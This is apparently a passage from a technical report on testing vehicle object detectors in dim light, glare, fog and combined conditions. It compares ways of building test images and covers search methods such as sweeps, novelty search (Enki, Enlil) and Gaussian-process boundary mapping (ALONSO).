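| Recorded | Time and place | Drawn by hand, with difficulty in the dark | Nothing, but the scenes also differ in other ways |
| Staged | Lamps, distance, clothing, speed | Cheap, because positions are known | Dummies and an unusually empty road |
| Edited | Strength of the effect, with the scene unchanged | Copied from the original | Whatever the edit leaves out |
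| Rendered | Everything in the simulated scene | Automatic | Materials, lens and sensor are only as good as their models |
| Generated | A description or an example image | Need checking, because objects can move or vanish | Brightness need not correspond to any real light level |

Recorded images are the most realistic but take the most work to prepare. Fursa and colleagues labelled 23,990 objects by hand in 3,058 real images, which would take about 200 hours at 30 seconds per object. In very dark images, people also miss some of the objects, which makes the detector's recall look better than it is. The matched day and night drives by Wang and colleagues can help, because a daytime image from the same place shows where the fixed objects are.

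Recorded scenes also differ in more than their light. People wear different clothes in the evening, and traffic changes. In Euro NCAP's own research, Palao and colleagues report that traffic cones by the road or a change in the position of parked cars sharply reduced the braking performance of some vehicles that had scored well in the standard test. If the dusk images contain more parked cars than the noon images, a tester could easily blame the light for an effect of the parked cars.

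Staging removes most of this variation. Euro NCAP requires laboratories to measure the positions of the car and the dummy to within 3 centimetres. It also tells them to record the illumination before every test if possible, and at least every 30 minutes. That interval is fine at midday but far too long at dusk, so a tester working in fading daylight needs a lux reading with every image.

Only rendering lets a tester place the sun exactly where they want it. Fursa and colleagues rebuilt their test track in a simulator and adjusted its brightness and contrast to maximize the detector's mAP. The detector still scored lower on the simulated images than on real ones, which the researchers attributed to the simulator's simple graphics and to training the detector only on real photographs. In moderate light, they considered the simulated score a useful lower bound on the real one. At very low light,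 however, edges stayed sharper in the darkened simulator images than in the real ones, which could make the simulated task too easy in the range where the company is looking for its threshold.

Generated images are better for finding kinds of scenes worth testing than for locating a threshold in lux. A generative model can turn a noon photograph into a convincing night scene, but it may brighten a pedestrian or replace a distant person with a lamp post, and the tester has no physical light level to report.

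Euro NCAP lets manufacturers use virtual tests to predict how their cars respond to a change in the dummy's speed or starting position. However, their evidence about illumination, such as low sun or darkness, must come from real driving rather than simulation.

### What darkening a photograph leaves out

Editing is popular because it keeps the scene and the labels fixed, so any change in recall must come from the edit. It is also fast. The dimming edit by Fursa and colleagues took 3 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, which is quick enough to darken a moving car's camera feed while testing the rest of its software.

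Darkening a finished daylight photograph, however, gets several things wrong, most importantly the noise. At 1,000 lux, the pedestrian's dark coat has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31. Reducing a linear image to 1% of its brightness shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so the ratio stays at about 31, apart from rounding. In a real image at 10 lux, the ratio would be 1.7.

Darkening a midday photograph also doesn't add the headlamps, street lamps and lit windows of a real street at 10 lux. The darkened photograph still has a dim sky and faint shadows from the sun, and it lacks the extra motion blur that a longer exposure would cause.

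These errors bias the results in opposite directions. Leaving out noise and blur makes the images too easy, so the detector appears to work in less light than it can. Nearby pedestrians are too dark when headlamps are left out, which makes the detector appear to need more light than it does. We can't tell which error is larger from the edited images alone.

Darkening an image from its raw sensor data gives it the right noise. If a pixel collected 1,000 electrons on average and the tester keeps each one with a probability of 1%, the new count has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √10, exactly the photon noise of a scene with a hundredth of the light. The tester then adds the read noise, applies the gain and runs the camera's usual processing. Adding headlamps is harder because their light falls off with the square of the distance, so the tester needs to know how far away the surface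 at each pixel is.

Backlight is even harder to add to a finished image. A pasted sun flare leaves the pedestrian lit from the front, with a shadow pointing the wrong way. Fursa and colleagues briefly tried the flare effect in their editing software and thought it looked fairly realistic. They thought correct shadows would be much harder, and suggested adding directional light in the simulator instead. Rendering or real photographs are probably better for a silhouette against a low sun.

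### Checking edited images against real ones

A tester can check an edit against a small set of real photographs. The tester puts a dummy and a grey card in a fixed scene, lowers the light in steps, and photographs each step with a lux meter beside the dummy. The tester then edits the brightest photograph to match each of the others and compares the edited photographs with the real ones.

The comparison should start with the noise on the card, where a large mismatch shows up before anyone runs a detector. If a pixel on the card collects 100 electrons in the real dim image and the read noise is 5 electrons, its standard deviation should be √(100 + 25), or about 11 electrons. A photograph that collected 10,000 electrons per pixel and was scaled down to 100 has a standard deviation of 1.

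The next check is whether the detector misses the same people in both sets, since equal scores can come from different misses. Suppose the real and edited sets each show the same 200 pedestrians, and the detector misses 60 in each. If the misses were unrelated, about 18 people would be missed in both sets by chance (60 × 60 / 200). An overlap of 20 would mean that the edit reproduces the number of misses but not the reasons for them. An overlap of 50 would be good evidence that it reproduces the real difficulty. Even two real photographs of the same scene won't produce identical misses, because their noise differs, so the overlap between two real sets is the fairest standard.

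The tester should also adjust the edit on some scenes and check it on others. In the racing experiment, the settings came from the same real mAP values they reproduce, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the edit works.

Published comparisons of artificial and real changes to images give mixed results. With the electron-thinning method of Pais and colleagues, mAP was very close to that on real dark images, although similar averages don't show that the detector missed the same people. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Many of those artificial changes were generic noise and blur, so the result is weaker evidence about an edit fitted to one camera. It is still a good reason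 not to choose between two detectors by their scores on darkened photographs alone.

A sensible approach for the company is to use edited images to find roughly where performance starts to fall, then spend its budget for real or staged images on that part of the range. If the threshold is 60 lux with the edited images and 90 lux with the real ones, the domain limit should be based on the real ones.

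## Searching for failures with sweeps and diversity-driven tests

### Lowering the light step by step

The company now has test images, a scale for the light and a requirement, and must choose which light levels to test. The simplest procedure is a sweep, in which the tester runs the detector in daylight, then lowers the light one step at a time and reruns it until F1 drops below 0.65.

Each step should divide the light by the same factor. Ten halvings cover the range from 10,000 lux to 10. If the tester instead went down in steps of 100 lux, the hundredth test would be at 100 lux, and none of the hundred would fall between 100 and 40 lux, where the detector starts to fail.

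Bisection is faster if less light always means worse detection. The tester tries a level in the middle of the band, such as 63 lux, and keeps the half in which the result changes from pass to fail. Three such tests narrow the band to two levels about 12% apart. But if the camera switches to a different exposure mode at 2,000 lux and the detector fails only there, bisection would probably never test that level, so it is safer to do a coarse sweep of the whole range first and then bisect.

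### The first failure in each image

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, turned the sweep into a score for comparing detectors. They run the detector M on an unedited image x and note the class and box of the object it recognises best. Then they apply an edit φ, such as darkening, at strengths i from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025. The first-failure coefficient is the lowest strength at which the class changes or the box moves too far from the original one:

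FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x) }

The detector's score for that edit is the average over all images. Pettersen and Zhu used 60 dashcam images and 40 from COCO, with seven edits. They tested the steps in order because it is unclear whether a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every higher one. The work was still quick: their experiments covered 57,400 edited images and took under 11 hours on a desktop computer. These are the results for the two lighting conditions closest to dusk and low sun:

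| Detector | Darkening: average | Darkening: standard deviation | Sun flare: average | Sun flare: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.988 | 0.015 | 0.844 | 0.136 |
| YOLOv11s | 0.905 | 0.242 | 0.527 | 0.255 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.886 | 0.244 | 0.504 | 0.293 |
| Detectron2 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.545 | 0.367 |

Faster R-CNN kept recognising its object until the image was almost black, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the detectors can work effectively at night. This conclusion is too optimistic because the darkened photographs lack the noise of photographs taken in the dark. Pettersen and Zhu note that the edit also leaves out headlamps, and that the darkening strengths need calibrating against real measurements before anyone can use them as limits.

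The score is also lenient because it counts only the best-recognised object. A detector can miss a distant pedestrian and still pass if it finds the large car in front. The score compares the detector's output with its own output on the clear image, not with labels drawn by a person. A detector that calls a van a car in daylight therefore passes as long as it keeps making the same mistake.

### What the average hides

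Faster R-CNN first fails in fog at an average strength of 0.70, so Pettersen and Zhu consider it dangerous to rely on the detector in fog above 70%. That limit is much too high. The standard deviation is 0.184, so if the first failures follow a bell curve, the detector has already failed on half of the images at a strength of 0.70 and on one in six at 0.52. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that a safe limit may have to take the standard deviation into account.

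Even the standard deviation can mislead. Detectron2's standard deviation for sun flare is 0.367, larger than the 0.29 that would result if first failures were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Many images must therefore fail at low strengths and many others only near the top of the scale, with fewer in between, so the average of 0.545 describes neither group. Pettersen and Zhu think object size, distance, background and the angle of the light probably explain much of the variation between images.

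Here is an invented example of two detectors with the same average on ten images:

| | First failures | Average | Images still passing at strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | Five at 0.55, five at 0.65 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Detector B | Five at 0.20, five at 1.00 | 0.60 | 5 |

If the task requires the detector to pass on at least eight images in ten, detector A's harmful threshold is 0.55 and detector B's is 0.20. The company should therefore keep the result for every image and plot the share that still passes at each strength. Continuing the sweep after the first failure takes little extra work and also shows whether the detector recovers.

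### Why random tests go to waste

A sweep suits a condition that one number can describe, but lens flare needs several. Langford simulated it with seven parameters: the horizontal position, height and radius of the light, the blur, the colour distortion, the width of the halo and the spacing of the ghost images. Ten values for each parameter give ten million combinations. Testing them all at one second each would take almost four months.

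The tester can instead draw combinations at random. This is easy and gives an unbiased sample of the chosen ranges, but it is inefficient when an outcome is rare. If a share p of all combinations produces that outcome, the tester needs about n / p draws to collect n examples. In Langford's random flares on Waymo images, the rarest outcome, a fall in recall of more than 5% over all objects, occurred in about 1.7% of draws. At that rate, collecting 400 examples takes roughly 24,000 draws, and the first 100 draws have almost a one-in-five chance of containing none.

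Random sampling is just as wasteful when failures are very common. In Langford's KITTI tests, most of the randomly sampled rain made the detector miss too many objects, and only about one sample in 21 did no significant harm. A tester would need many random samples to find even a few examples of rain the detector can handle.

A search that only maximises the number of failures tends to return near copies of the first one it finds, which add little to the search for a cause. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives the example of car interiors that differ only in the slight rotation of a piece of luggage.

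### Novelty search

Novelty search rewards a test for being different from earlier tests. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes it as maximising the novelty of behaviour instead of optimising a fixed goal. Langford's tool Enki applies the idea to environmental conditions. For lens flare, the procedure would work like this:

1. Describe each flare as a list of numbers scaled from 0 to 1. A shortened list might be (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1), for the light's horizontal position, height, radius and halo width.
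2. Draw ten flares at random, add each to a sample of labelled images, and run the detector on them.
3. Record the detector's behaviour under each flare as a second list of numbers. Enki uses F-scores, the share of the network's neurons that become active, and the pattern of active neurons.
4. Score each flare by how much this behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours in an archive of earlier flares.
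5. Add flares with a high enough score to the archive. If it then holds more than 50, remove those that contribute least to its variety.
6. Pick parents for the next ten flares by comparing a few at a time and choosing the most novel.
7. Join the start of one parent's list to the end of another's, shift a few of the numbers slightly, and test the new flares as in step 2.

For example, the parents (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9), cut in the middle, produce the child (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9). Each number in the child then has a 14% chance of a small random shift. Langford repeated the cycle for 50 generations, testing about 500 conditions in total.

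The score in step 4 is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours in the archive:

novelty(p) = (1/k) × Σ ‖p − pᵢ‖

Here p is the behaviour under the new condition, and the sum runs over the k archived behaviours pᵢ that are closest to it. Langford set k to 3. Suppose the company applies this to dim light and records only recall over all objects. Its archive holds the four levels from the earlier example, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 40 lux, with recalls of 0.80, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.52. It now tests two more:

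| New level | Recall | Distances to the three nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lux | 0.78 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.023 |
| 60 lux | 0.63 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.16 | 0.127 |

The test at 60 lux is only 20 lux away from an archived one, but it scores over five times as high as the test at 500 lux because it produces detector behaviour that the archived tests don't cover. The search therefore runs more tests where performance changes quickly, which often includes the area around the harmful threshold. However, it gives just as much weight to the difference between a recall of 0.1 and one of 0.2, which doesn't matter to a company that needs a much higher recall.

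### Enki's results with brightness

Enki produced harder tests than random sampling did. The recall of Langford's KITTI detector was on average 6 percentage points lower with Enki's brightness settings than with random ones, and 3 points lower with its contrast settings. The difference was much larger for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, whose accuracy was 53 points lower with Enki's brightness settings than with random ones. Part of that gap is probably trivial, because the permitted range included a black image, on which any model fails.

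Langford also compared Enki with DeepTest, an older method that searches for images activating as many neurons as possible, on the theory that unusual activity exposes errors. Dark images were harder for the detector but activated fewer neurons, so DeepTest's search led towards easier images. The KITTI detector's recall was almost 10 points higher on DeepTest's brightness settings than on Enki's. Enki avoids this problem because it looks for varied neuron activity, including unusually low activity.

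### Enlil's search within one kind of behaviour

Enki searches for conditions that make the detector behave differently, even if the conditions look alike. If one flare hides a pedestrian and an almost identical one does not, both are worth keeping. Langford's second tool, Enlil, searches for conditions that differ but have the same kind of effect on the detector. For pedestrian misses, it might keep a small flare on the left, a wide halo in the middle and a row of ghost images on the right.

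Enlil sorts detector behaviour into three categories, based on how far recall falls for all objects and for pedestrians, and runs a separate search for each. After each generation, it drops every condition outside the target category. Its novelty score then compares the remaining conditions by their settings and by the detector's behaviour under them. Because behaviour within a category is similar, most of the novelty has to come from the settings.

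Langford tested Enlil with a RetinaNet detector on KITTI and Waymo street images, as part of work published in 2022. On unedited Waymo images its average recall was 95%, far above the 74% of the earlier Waymo detector, so the training or the counting probably differed. The aim was a set of 1,200 conditions with 400 in each category, as training data for a behaviour oracle. These are the numbers of conditions that each method would have to try:

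| Images and condition | Random results (all objects : pedestrians : success) | Random draws needed | Enlil's candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 19 : 1 : 6 | 15,285 | 1,691 |
| KITTI, lens flare | 1 : 1 : 13 | 6,286 | 1,431 |
| KITTI, raindrop on lens | 1 : 1 : 4 | 2,712 | 1,428 |
| KITTI, rainfall | 19 : 1 : 1 | 8,581 | 1,581 |
| Waymo, fog | 6 : 2 : 1 | 3,650 | 1,437 |
| Waymo, lens flare | 1 : 8 : 50 | 24,233 | 1,409 |
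| Waymo, raindrop on lens | 1 : 3 : 16 | 8,103 | 1,421 |
| Waymo, rainfall | 9 : 1 : 1 | 4,362 | 1,473 |

Random sampling would have needed 17 times as many tests as Enlil for lens flare on Waymo, but only about twice as many for raindrops on KITTI. The figures for random sampling are projections from the shares that Langford observed, not completed runs.

Enlil's search takes about an hour longer per trial than random sampling on one workstation. If each condition takes a second to test, random sampling would need almost seven hours to produce a balanced set of Waymo flares, so Enlil is worth the extra hour. For KITTI raindrops, random sampling would be faster because it would need only 45 minutes. The company can tell which case applies by first testing a few hundred random conditions and counting the outcomes. Langford notes that the overhead also depends on the number of parameters, the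 size of the archive and the computation each evaluation requires.

Langford names two further limits. Results vary between runs because the search, the random sampling and the training of the networks all involve chance, so the reported figures are averages over several runs. The conditions are also simulated, so the failures may not carry over to real weather. This is a serious concern for lens flare, because the seven parameters may describe a combination of halo, ghosts and light source that no real lens could produce. Langford suggests using the results to guide tests with real phenomena, such as placing water drops on the lens where the search found harmful ones. The equivalent for flare would be to place a real lamp in the same part of the camera's view as the simulated light source.

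### Why an archive of failures gives no failure rate

Two thirds of the conditions in Enlil's balanced archive make the detector fail because two of the archive's three categories are failures, so that share can't be used to estimate how often the detector will fail on the road. The random sample is more informative. In it, nine of every 59 Waymo flares did significant harm, or about 15%, but that rate holds only for flares drawn evenly from Langford's ranges. On a real road, how often flares occur depends on the season, the direction of the street and how dirty the lens is. To estimate a failure rate in use, the company would have to weight each condition by how often its cars encounter it.

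The archive also doesn't contain a boundary. Suppose it holds one flare that the detector can handle and another that it cannot. Performance must cross the requirement somewhere between them, but the two may differ in all seven parameters, and the archive doesn't show which differences matter. Enlil spreads its conditions out within each category, so two of them would fall just either side of the boundary only by chance. Another tool, DeepJanus, searches for the edges of failure regions. According to *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, it combines novelty search with an algorithm that optimises several goals at once.

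Such a search gives the company a varied list of failures, which may reveal causes that nobody had thought of.

### The shadow on the runway

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) examined TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along a runway. A neural network estimates the plane's position from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a controller steers towards the centreline. Boeing gave them the network without saying which images it was trained on, so they did not know where to expect gaps.

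The testers ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator and varied the plane's starting position and direction, the cloud type, the amount of rain, and the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. The plane had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Failures were common enough that random sampling found many. The plane met the requirement in 55.2% of over 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1% of them.

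For every run, the testers recorded all the settings and a margin, which was positive if the plane met the requirement and negative if it did not. They then plotted the margin against each setting. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. Dark stratus clouds made the results at 8 am much worse, which fits this explanation.

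At 2 pm, however, the same clouds improved the results. Under a clear sky, TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time of day, but poorly between 2 and 3 pm, even though the images were still bright. When the testers compared images from different times, they noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

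They checked this with a sweep. They kept the sky clear, varied only the time of day, and ran the tests once as usual and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared without shadows, so the shadow was indeed a cause. In another check, they replaced the network's estimates with the plane's true position and repeated the failed cases. The plane then always met the requirement, which ruled out the controller. (Retraining on a wide range of conditions later removed the dependence on the time of day.)

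A sweep of brightness alone would probably have found the early-morning problem and missed the shadow. TaxiNet is not an object detector, but the same thing could happen with one, since a low sun also casts long shadows of people and parked cars. A good way to find such causes is to search widely for a factor that might be responsible, then run an experiment that changes only that factor.

Fremont and colleagues also tried a sampler that shifts towards settings that cause failures. After about 1,200 runs on a retrained version of the network, it gave a 79% probability to starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, close to an intersection that hides the markings, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. This collects more examples of a known problem efficiently, but leaves few tests for finding a different one.

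Simulator runs also take time, and four thousand runs of 30 seconds amount to 33 hours of simulated taxiing. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model of the environment to predict which tests will fail, so that only those need to be checked in the simulator. The study excludes exact replays of known failures and counts how many distinct kinds of failure each method finds. It tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the approach would still need to be tried on detectors.

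### Searches with generative models

Enki and Enlil depend on someone writing an edit for each condition. Many newer tools instead search the images that a generative model can produce. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) calls these latent-space methods, after the lists of numbers from which such a model builds an image. Mimicry, for example, blends two of these lists until a classifier gives two classes nearly equal confidence. GIFTbench recombines and mutates these lists, much as Enki does with its flares. *SeFaR* (2026) also cites Designator, a 2025 tool that adds a generative network to search-based testing in simulated Martian landscapes.

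*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which uses gradients instead of evolution to search for failures. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, produces a street scene. HyNeA then adjusts a small attached network, for up to 2,500 steps per image, to make the detector assign a wrong class while changing the picture as little as possible. The researchers tested it on image classifiers and on YOLOv8 with driving scenes. Across these tasks, it found 20–100% more relevant failures than Mimicry and GIFTbench in a similar time, and people rated its images as up to 90% more realistic.

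HyNeA is less suited to finding lighting failures. It measures change by the difference in pixel values, and darkening a whole scene changes nearly every pixel, so the method discourages the kind of change dusk causes. For detectors, it also considers only the five most confident detections and tries to change their class, so the search leaves out any pedestrian who was not among those five.

*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) comes closer to a sweep, using image generators to change one attribute of a scene at a time so that a tester can link a failure to a cause. The company could use this approach to test whether a wet road or a lit shop window makes detection at dusk harder, which is difficult to do by simply darkening an image.

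Generated images can also cause detector errors that real ones would not. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted generated objects into street photographs and ran control tests to check whether detectors were responding to the object or to the edge of the inserted patch. One test inserted a white or grey oval instead of an object. The company could run a similar check by having the generator redraw a pedestrian without changing the light. If the detector then misses the person, the generator caused the error, not the light.

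*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* adds a more direct check by rebuilding the failing scenes in the real world and comparing the model's answers. The company could do the same on a test track with a dummy, a lamp and a lux meter. Rebuilding one scene from each group of similar failures would be enough to show which groups are worth measuring properly.

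## Mapping the boundary when conditions combine

Dark roads are often also wet or foggy. Suppose the company has varied darkness and fog separately in its tests, and its detector meets the requirement down to 60 lux in clear air and down to a visibility of 100 metres in daylight. These two thresholds don't show whether the car can drive at 80 lux with a visibility of 150 metres, even though each condition is within its own limit.

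### Why two tolerable conditions can cause a failure

Suppose that in clear daylight the difference in brightness between the pedestrian's dark coat and the hedge is 12 times the noise, and that the detector needs a ratio of at least 3. If the light falls to a ninth, the difference also falls to a ninth, but photon noise falls only to a third, so the ratio drops to 4. Fog that lets through a third of the light from the coat and the hedge also reduces the ratio to 4, or slightly less, because the fog adds light and noise of its own. The detector still works in either condition alone, but together they reduce the ratio to about 1.3, and it misses the pedestrian.

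Li and colleagues found an example in three consecutive frames from KITTI, with fog and darkness added by editing. The detector YOLO11s met a requirement of F1 ≥ 0.65 on all three frames when either fog or low light alone was at a quarter of its maximum strength. With both at a quarter, it raised no false alarms but missed vehicles in every frame. It found two of the four vehicles in the first and third frames, giving an F1 of 0.67. In the second frame it found one of four, and the F1 of 0.40 failed the requirement.

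In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues use "corner cases" to mean scenarios in which a system can handle each parameter alone but not the combination. Conditions can also offset each other. In the aircraft taxiing experiment, dark clouds made the results worse in the morning but better in the afternoon, when they hid the plane's shadow. No general rule for adding up separate thresholds could cover both effects, so the combinations have to be tested. Many benchmarks still don't test them. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests detectors that search for people from the air, applies its conditions one at a time and lists this as a limitation, since a real night flood combines several.

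The company therefore needs a capability boundary, which separates the combinations of conditions that pass from those that fail. For two conditions, it is a line on a plot of, for example, darkness against fog, and for three it is a surface. The obvious way to find it is to test a full grid, which at nine levels per condition takes 9 tests for one condition, 81 for two, 729 for three and 59,049 for five. If each test uses all 7,481 labelled KITTI images, three conditions require about 5.5 million detector runs. At 25 milliseconds each, that is 38 hours for one detector, not counting the time to edit the images. On a test track, 729 combinations would take years.

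### Predicting F1 at untested settings

Most of those tests are unnecessary because similar settings usually give similar results. If the detector fails clearly in thick fog at 20 lux, it will almost certainly fail in slightly thicker fog at 15 lux. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses this similarity to predict F1 at every untested setting from the tests run so far, and it gives each prediction a standard deviation.

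The model treats F1 at any two settings as correlated, more strongly the closer they are. Li and colleagues scale every condition from 0 (absent) to 1 (strongest) and use a squared-exponential correlation with a length scale of 0.24:

r = exp(−d² / (2 × 0.24²))

Here d is the distance between the two settings. Suppose that before any test the company expects an F1 of m = 0.70 everywhere, with a standard deviation of s = 0.10. It then measures y = 0.60 at one setting. Ignoring measurement noise, the model predicts m + r(y − m) at another setting, with a standard deviation of s√(1 − r²). The probability of meeting the requirement t is the share of the resulting bell curve that lies above t:

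P(pass) = Φ((prediction − t) / standard deviation)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With t = 0.65, the single measurement gives these results:

| Distance from the test | Correlation | Predicted F1 | Standard deviation | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 65% |

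The model predicts another failure close to the failed test, but half the scale away its prediction has almost returned to the company's initial belief.

With many tests, the same calculation uses matrices. Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, give the formulas for m = 0. With m included, they become:

prediction = m + kᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹(y − m)

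variance = s² − kᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹k

Here y lists the measured F1 values, K contains the covariances between the tested settings, k contains those between the tested settings and the new one, and ε is the measurement noise. The inverse matrix prevents two nearly identical tests from counting as independent evidence. The formula for the variance does not include y, so for a fixed correlation function, the company can calculate before running a test how much it would reduce the uncertainty.

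The model helps considerably even if the company chooses its tests badly. Li and colleagues used randomly chosen tests to predict the untested settings in two ways. Copying the result of the nearest test gave 8.8% wrong decisions, while the Gaussian process gave 3.3%.

### Choosing the next test

Each test also provides information about neighbouring settings, so it is better for the company to choose the next test that removes the most doubt overall than to test the setting whose result is most uncertain. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010) developed this approach in *Sequential design of computer experiments* for simulations too slow to run thousands of times, and called it stepwise uncertainty reduction. Li and colleagues adapted it to detectors in a method called ALONSO.

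The doubt about one setting is p(1 − p), where p is its probability of passing. This is 0.25 if p is 0.5, and 0.09 if p is 0.9 or 0.1. U is the total doubt over all untested settings. For each candidate test, the method considers several F1 values the test might return, calculates what U would be after each, and averages the results. It then picks the candidate with the largest expected fall in U. To save time, it considers at most 16 candidates: the eight settings closest to the requirement relative to their uncertainty and the eight with the largest standard deviation.

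Li and colleagues work through one choice in detail, for YOLO11s on a grid of fog against low light. They had tested seven of the 81 settings: the centre, the four corners and two random ones. At fog 0.5 and low light 0.875, the model predicted an F1 of 0.65838 with a standard deviation of 0.07774. The requirement was 0.65, so the probability of passing was:

Φ((0.65838 − 0.65) / 0.07774) = Φ(0.108) = 0.543

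The doubt about this setting was 0.543 × 0.457 = 0.248. A test there would remove that doubt and, on average, another 1.278 from the other 73 untested settings, or 1.526 in total. A test at the next best setting, fog 0.625 and low light 0.75, would remove 1.499. The researchers chose the first setting for the eighth test, and the detector narrowly failed with an F1 of 0.64307.

By the fifteenth test, the model's predictions had become less uncertain. At fog 0.375 and the same low light, it predicted 0.673 with a standard deviation of 0.025, so the probability of passing was 0.823. Another candidate's outcome was more uncertain (0.190 compared with 0.146), but testing it would have reduced uncertainty elsewhere by less (0.185 compared with 0.259). The chosen test returned 0.66807, a pass. A straight line between the two results crosses 0.65 at fog 0.465, which gives one point on the boundary.

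After each test, ALONSO counts the untested settings whose 90% interval still includes the requirement. It stops testing once this count has been at or below 10% of the grid three times in a row.

### The ALONSO experiment

To check the method against the right answers, Li and colleagues first measured the full grids. They edited all 7,481 labelled KITTI training images to show fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, alone and in combinations of two or three, excluding any that paired rain with falling snow. This gave 4,201 distinct settings, or more than 31 million edited images for each detector.

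The edits use the estimated distance to each point in the image. At fog strength s, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object d metres away is exp(−0.06sd). At full strength (s = 1), the camera receives 17% of the light from a car at 30 metres and 5% from one at 50 metres. Stronger rain or snow adds more particles and leaves the existing ones in place.

The researchers tested how well YOLO11s, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based RT-DETR-L detected vehicles, not pedestrians. They used a score cut-off of 0.25 and a minimum overlap of 0.5, and pooled the counts from all images before computing F1. The required F1 of 0.65 was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached in clear conditions.

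They then simulated the search by revealing one measured result at a time. For 19 combinations of a detector and three conditions, the grid contained both passes and failures. They started the search ten times on each, for a total of 190 runs. ALONSO stopped after an average of 69.3 tests, instead of the 729 needed to cover the full grid. In 188 runs, it misjudged at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones by the time it stopped.

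The saving grows with the number of conditions. In a matched comparison, the full grid needed 1.2 times as many tests as ALONSO for one condition, 4 times as many for two and 10.4 times as many for three. A company interested only in dim light can therefore use a simple sweep.

The finished map also shows how close a setting is to failure. With fog, low light and rain all at one third, the model predicted that YOLO11s would reach an F1 of 0.687, and a test gave 0.680. The nearest point on the boundary was 0.16 away on the scale from 0 to 1. This distance is often more useful to the company than the F1 margin, because it shows how much worse conditions can get before the detector fails. Where F1 changes slowly, a setting with a small F1 margin can still be far from the boundary.

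### Why each detector needs its own map

The detector with the highest F1 in clear conditions was the only one to fail in moderate fog and the strongest low light:

| Detector | F1, clear | F1, fog 0.5 and low light 1.0 | Settings passed, of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s still passed at far more settings overall, so the clear-weather result was a reasonable guide to which detector was better in general, though it poorly predicted what would happen at a particular setting. RT-DETR-L lost only 0.03 in this combination, but it started 0.05 above the requirement, so slightly worse weather was enough to make it fail. At 63% of all settings, some of the three detectors passed and others failed.

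Li and colleagues also measured what happens if someone uses the map of one detector to make decisions about another. With the detector's own map, 0.95% of decisions were wrong. With another detector's map, 34.5% were wrong. (These maps came from a fixed schedule of tests, so the first figure is higher than ALONSO's own error rate.)

A simpler alternative is to assume that all detectors have the same pattern of weaknesses and differ only by a constant amount of F1. With the same total number of tests, this assumption led to wrong decisions 12.3% of the time, and with three times as many tests, 5.2%. A constant shifts F1 equally under all conditions, so it cannot correct for a detector that handles darkness better than others but fog worse.

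These detectors have very different designs. A retrained version of the same detector still needs its own measurement, but it would probably differ less from its predecessor, so the company could start testing near the old boundary.

### Other ways to choose tests

Li and colleagues compared ten selection rules, all with the same Gaussian process. A run reached the target when it had at most 5% wrong decisions on each side of the boundary and at most 10% of the grid unresolved, and stayed within those limits in all later tests. Runs that did not reach the target within the 128-test limit count as 128 in the averages. The last column covers decisions at settings between the grid points, with a fixed number of tests, for one, two and three conditions.

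| Rule | What it tests next | Average tests, three conditions | Runs on target, of 190 | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALONSO | Setting that removes most doubt overall | 67.5 | 190 | 0.25% |
| Expected feasibility | Setting expected to be closest to the requirement, within a band | 68.9 | 190 | 0.47% |
| HiddenGems, as described | Alternates between the boundary and unexplored areas | 76.2 | 190 | 0.29% |
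| Straddle | Setting near the requirement and uncertain | 88.0 | 174 | 0.38% |
| HiddenGems, as in its pseudocode | As above, with the opposite schedule | 92.9 | 160 | 0.75% |
| Nested grid | Finer and finer grid | 108.3 | 150 | 0.95% |
| Maximum variance | Most uncertain setting | 113.2 | 120 | 0.84% |
| Maximin distance | Setting farthest from any test | 117.3 | 116 | 1.13% |
| Random | Any untested setting | 124.0 | 58 | 1.45% |
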